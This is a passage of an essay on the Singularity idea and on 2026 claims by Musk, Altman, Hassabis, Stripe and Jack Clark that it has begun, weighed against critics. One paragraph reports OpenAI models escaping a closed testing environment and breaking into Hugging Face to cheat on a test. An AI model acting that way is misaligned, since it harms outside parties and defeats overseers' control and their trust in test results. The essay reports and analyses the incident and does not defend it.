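2. By 2025, a robot body that keeps a living human brain alive after the person's own body fails.
3. By 2035, an artificial brain that can receive a person's mind.
4. By 2045, a body made of something like a hologram.

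In 2012 Itskov wrote to the billionaires on the *Forbes* rich list, offering them immortality and asking for their support. His second deadline, for putting a living human brain in a robot, has passed without anyone achieving it.

Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. The job gave him a respectability that no institute could, but Google wanted him for his work on language, and one of his team's products suggested short replies to emails. Twelve years later he still forecast human-level AI by 2029, and Google and its rivals had started to make something like it a business goal.

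### What the hopeful and the fearful share

The two wings disagree mainly about what will happen if nobody takes special care. Kurzweil expects machines that grow out of human civilisation to respect it. Yudkowsky thinks people would not survive if a superhuman machine pursued most of the goals it might end up with. He and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

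Believers who fear the Singularity have kept most of the original belief. They still expect machines to surpass people, and they expect what happens next to determine the course of history. Many also think that if the change goes well, people could stop ageing and settle other star systems.

Warnings about advanced AI even encouraged people to build it. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is mostly about how advanced AI could destroy humanity.

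Bostrom concluded from surveys of AI experts, rather than from Kurzweil's curves, that machines would probably match human intelligence by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the older belief influenced the experts' estimates. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted for the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that its creators had run. This worry about the method is reasonable, but if enthusiasts did bias the answers, they don't seem to have made the dates too early, since the middle of the century now looks late for human-level AI.

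### "The Gentle Singularity"

The word "Singularity" had gone out of fashion among AI researchers by the time Altman revived it in a June 2025 essay. His version is very mild. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes, though intelligence and energy would be "wildly abundant". He thought people would get used to each new wonder and then start to demand it, and he hoped humanity would pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence.

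Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. Kelly had used almost the same observation to argue that the Singularity would never arrive, whereas Altman was describing one already under way. This makes it hard to say what would count as its arrival.

He came closest to giving a measure when he pointed to the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also made some testable predictions. He said 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and AI's mathematical proofs have confirmed that. He was less sure about robots that could do real-world tasks, which he thought might arrive in 2027.

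Critics thought the gentleness was a sales technique. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "pitches". That comparison is a little unfair to Altman's essay, in which he warns that whole classes of jobs will disappear and lists making AI do what people really want as the first task. But he writes far more about the benefits than about how to accomplish that task.

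### The declarations of 2026

In January 2026 Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reported the remark just as xAI, Musk's AI company, completed a $20 billion funding round. Musk compared the Singularity to an event horizon to mean that there is no way back, not that nobody can see ahead.

By the end of that month, Musk was calling it "the very early stages" in response to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. He added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). The true figure is about one part in twenty trillion, so by that measure almost everything is still to come. In the summer he used a different measure, saying that AI was "already superhuman at many things" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). That is true, but pocket calculators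 have been superhuman at arithmetic for fifty years, and Musk did not list which things matter.

Electrek (2026) is dismissive because Musk has a poor record of predictions. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2025. When it didn't, he moved the date to 2026.

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that the remark was deliberate and that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated it. He based it on how close he thought AGI was, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in four years or even sooner. He told an audience at the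 Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster. The word "foothills" places the singularity in the future, so Hassabis was making a forecast, and it will be clear by about 2030 whether he was right.

Altman went further in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he had been waiting for it all his life. He gave no way to measure this. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets him as meaning that AI can now improve itself.

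Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. The timing encouraged reporters to treat the incident as possible proof of the Singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who did not think the incident was enough. Jackson said that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. His objection is a good one if the Singularity means machines becoming independent, but it matters less if the word means AI speeding up research, which machines under human control could do just as well.

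### A date chosen by a payments company

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, began counting the days of the singularity in the spring. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded at the company's conference, Patrick recalls opening the event on "day 119 of the singularity". In August, Stripe (2026) told investors in a letter that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity".

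The founders called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and distanced themselves from the "millenarian forecasts" often attached to it. They meant only that some long-running trends had suddenly bent upwards, above all the rate at which people start companies. Gizmodo mocked this as the only meaningful evidence in the letter, but Stripe later gave more evidence. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, and that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled. The typical business that joined in 2026 was also earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

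These are large changes, but Stripe's data cover an unusual part of the economy. Its founders wrote that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Kahn also cites an analysis of American census data that found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any rise in larger ones. This is consistent with AI agents letting people work without employees. That is an important change in business, but it is far from the end of the human era.

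The Collisons also ask their investors to imagine a "quadrillion-dollar world", an economy nearly ten times the present size. Even without a Singularity, the economy would reach that size in about 75 years at an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed case in October, in a lecture to officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the Singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says this year brought convincing evidence that it has begun.

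His measure is whether AI can do frontier science. He points to AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and other famous mathematical problems, viruses researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He thinks AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity.

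Clark's measure is better than the others because it concerns the mechanism that Good and Vinge described, in which machines take over the work of discovery. But his strongest examples come from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Progress in biology is slower. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports that even Altman, who expects great progress in medicine, admits that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up a field where experiments take time and data is scarce.

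In December Altman said on another podcast that people in San Francisco were right "that we are on the eve of the singularity". Over 18 months he had said that the world was past the event horizon, then in the Singularity, and then just before it. He expected the Singularity because he thought the next models, given enough computing power, would invent things that had been impossible to invent, perhaps including nanobots and space elevators.

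In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus argues that nobody should take such remarks seriously, because nobody knows what "Singularity" means and chief executives make outlandish claims as part of their job. This is fair to Altman, whose sequence of dates makes sense only if the word's meaning keeps changing. It is less fair to Clark, who defines his term and gives evidence, or to Hassabis, who gives a date.

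### What the new meaning leaves out

Most of these speakers use "Singularity" to mean rapid change driven by AI. Vinge would not have accepted that definition, because for him the Singularity required minds greater than human ones. Stripe's definition could be met even if AI remained a tool for small businesses.

People who use the image of the horizon have also mostly dropped the claim that the future beyond it is unpredictable. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but he also forecast what was inside. According to the Chinese news service 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), he said that Anthropic's internal model had American output rising from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if the technology kept improving. That would take growth of nine or ten per cent a year, compared with the usual two or three. The strong form of the unpredictability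 claim would rule out an economic forecast with a number and a date.

In December, Altman returned to Vinge's horizon, this time as a reason to stop before reaching it. He wants a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

None of the 2026 declarations depends on uploading. In 2018, though, Altman paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his own would be uploaded to the cloud. The closest his 2025 essay comes to uploading is a remark that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably decide to "plug in" through connections between brains and computers.

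Other people still talk about merging with machines, but often for a new reason. Kurzweil, who according to Fortune now advises a brain-interface company called Subsense, sees merging as the next step in human growth. Musk founded another such company, Neuralink. Kahn writes that Musk and Altman have both described merging as necessary because they see it as people's only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. On this view, people would connect their brains to computers to keep up, and whether they would also escape death is a separate matter.

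The change of meaning makes the declarations easier to defend but less relevant to immortality. A company can show that AI proves theorems or that more people are starting businesses, but neither fact is evidence of whether a scan could preserve a person.

### A prophecy that helps itself come true

Some critics care less about whether the Singularity is coming than about what the belief does in the meantime. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They argue that the strongest version of this view, which treats the transformation as certain, can make itself true:

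1. A company or government comes to believe that somebody will inevitably build AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage.
3. The company or government therefore tries to be first, whatever the risks.
4. Its rivals see this and do the same, which makes AGI more likely to arrive.

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had used the same competition as evidence that nobody could prevent the Singularity. Fisher and Severini argue instead that because the race depends partly on belief, people who doubted the outcome would have more room to choose a different one.

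Jack Clark's public remarks illustrate how someone can regard the AI race as terrible and still see no way to leave it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* gives the theme of his May lecture at Oxford as "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not." NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that he said in the lecture that AI might kill everyone on the planet and that developers should slow down, but named international competition as an obstacle.

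Companies can race to build AGI without believing it is inevitable. Two companies that each gave it a one in five chance would still have reason to hurry if each feared the other might build it first. Doubt about the Singularity would weaken the race, but ending it would still require an agreement that each company trusted the other to keep.

Fisher and Severini also say that strong transformationalists rely on something closer to faith than to science, because they have to assume that machines can be intelligent and that past patterns of progress will continue. Since the paper appeared in January 2025, AI has settled the first assumption for most practical purposes, but whether progress will continue at the same pace is still an open question. Fisher and Severini claim only that technical expertise is not enough to prove the transformationalists right, and they do not claim to have shown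 them wrong.

### Money and attention

The belief also helps companies raise money and recruit people. Musk made his January announcement as investors were giving xAI $20 billion. In their letter, the Collisons announced Stripe's largest ever acquisition and cited the Singularity's unpredictability as a reason to keep the company private. Clark spoke while Anthropic was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Electrek connects Musk's claims with falling sales at his car company, Tesla.

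The timing suggests a financial motive, but only weakly, because AI companies are nearly always raising money and almost any statement by their leaders would coincide with it. Some people also make sacrifices to act on the belief. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving with several top researchers to start a company that aims to automate scientific discovery. This suggests that they are sincere, but they could still be mistaken, and their new company also needs investors.

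The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack in 2024, in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists, in this sense, are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.)

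Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited their ideals from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also argue that the promise of utopia makes AGI seem to need no justification, which lets companies talk about benefiting all humanity while their products discriminate against people and concentrate power.

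Gebru and Torres's most practical argument is about testing. Engineers can test a system for reading X-rays because they know what it is supposed to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can list the tests it would have to pass. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Their argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and it raises a serious problem for anyone who promises safe AGI.

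### What can be said in reply

One objection is that the acronym groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while Altman runs one of the companies trying to build it. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. An argument against Kurzweil's confidence is not an argument against Yudkowsky's fears, and someone can care about future generations without wanting to upload minds.

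Gebru and Torres could answer that these people still share the belief that superhuman AI would determine humanity's future, and that their disagreements start from that belief. This is largely true of Yudkowsky and Altman, as their common history shows. It is a weaker reason to include people who mainly want to prevent malaria. The link with eugenics, like the religious parallels, does not show what the idea's present supporters want.

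Believers can also point out that they warned of danger early. I. J. Good worried in 1965 about whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and Yudkowsky took up the problem in about 2001, long before any company had a product to protect, so the warnings cannot have begun as advertising for AI companies. They may have worked as advertising later, because a machine that could destroy the world must also be very powerful. Altman credits Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist, with helping to start the industry.

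The claim that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public's worries, but it does not show how donors divide their money or what lawmakers spend time on, where distraction would do the most damage.

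Leaders who use the word "singularity" now also ask for limits. Hassabis fears a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and wants "smart regulation". Clark asked the officials in Bangkok for strict international rules and said they had only a few years to prepare. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", told his interviewers in December that he was not very confident that AI could fully take over its own improvement without something going wrong for people. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman had proposed a cap on AI's intelligence a week earlier.

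These requests weaken the charge that the leaders treat everything as inevitable, because people don't ask for limits they think are impossible. But Altman also said in the same interview that the trend towards AI inventing new things "seems certain at this point". The two statements are compatible if he thinks AI will invent new things but people can still decide how quickly it improves itself.

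Altman wants the limits to apply to all the companies. That is sensible, since a company that stopped alone might fall behind. It is also easy to ask for, because OpenAI would not have to slow down until its rivals had agreed to do the same.
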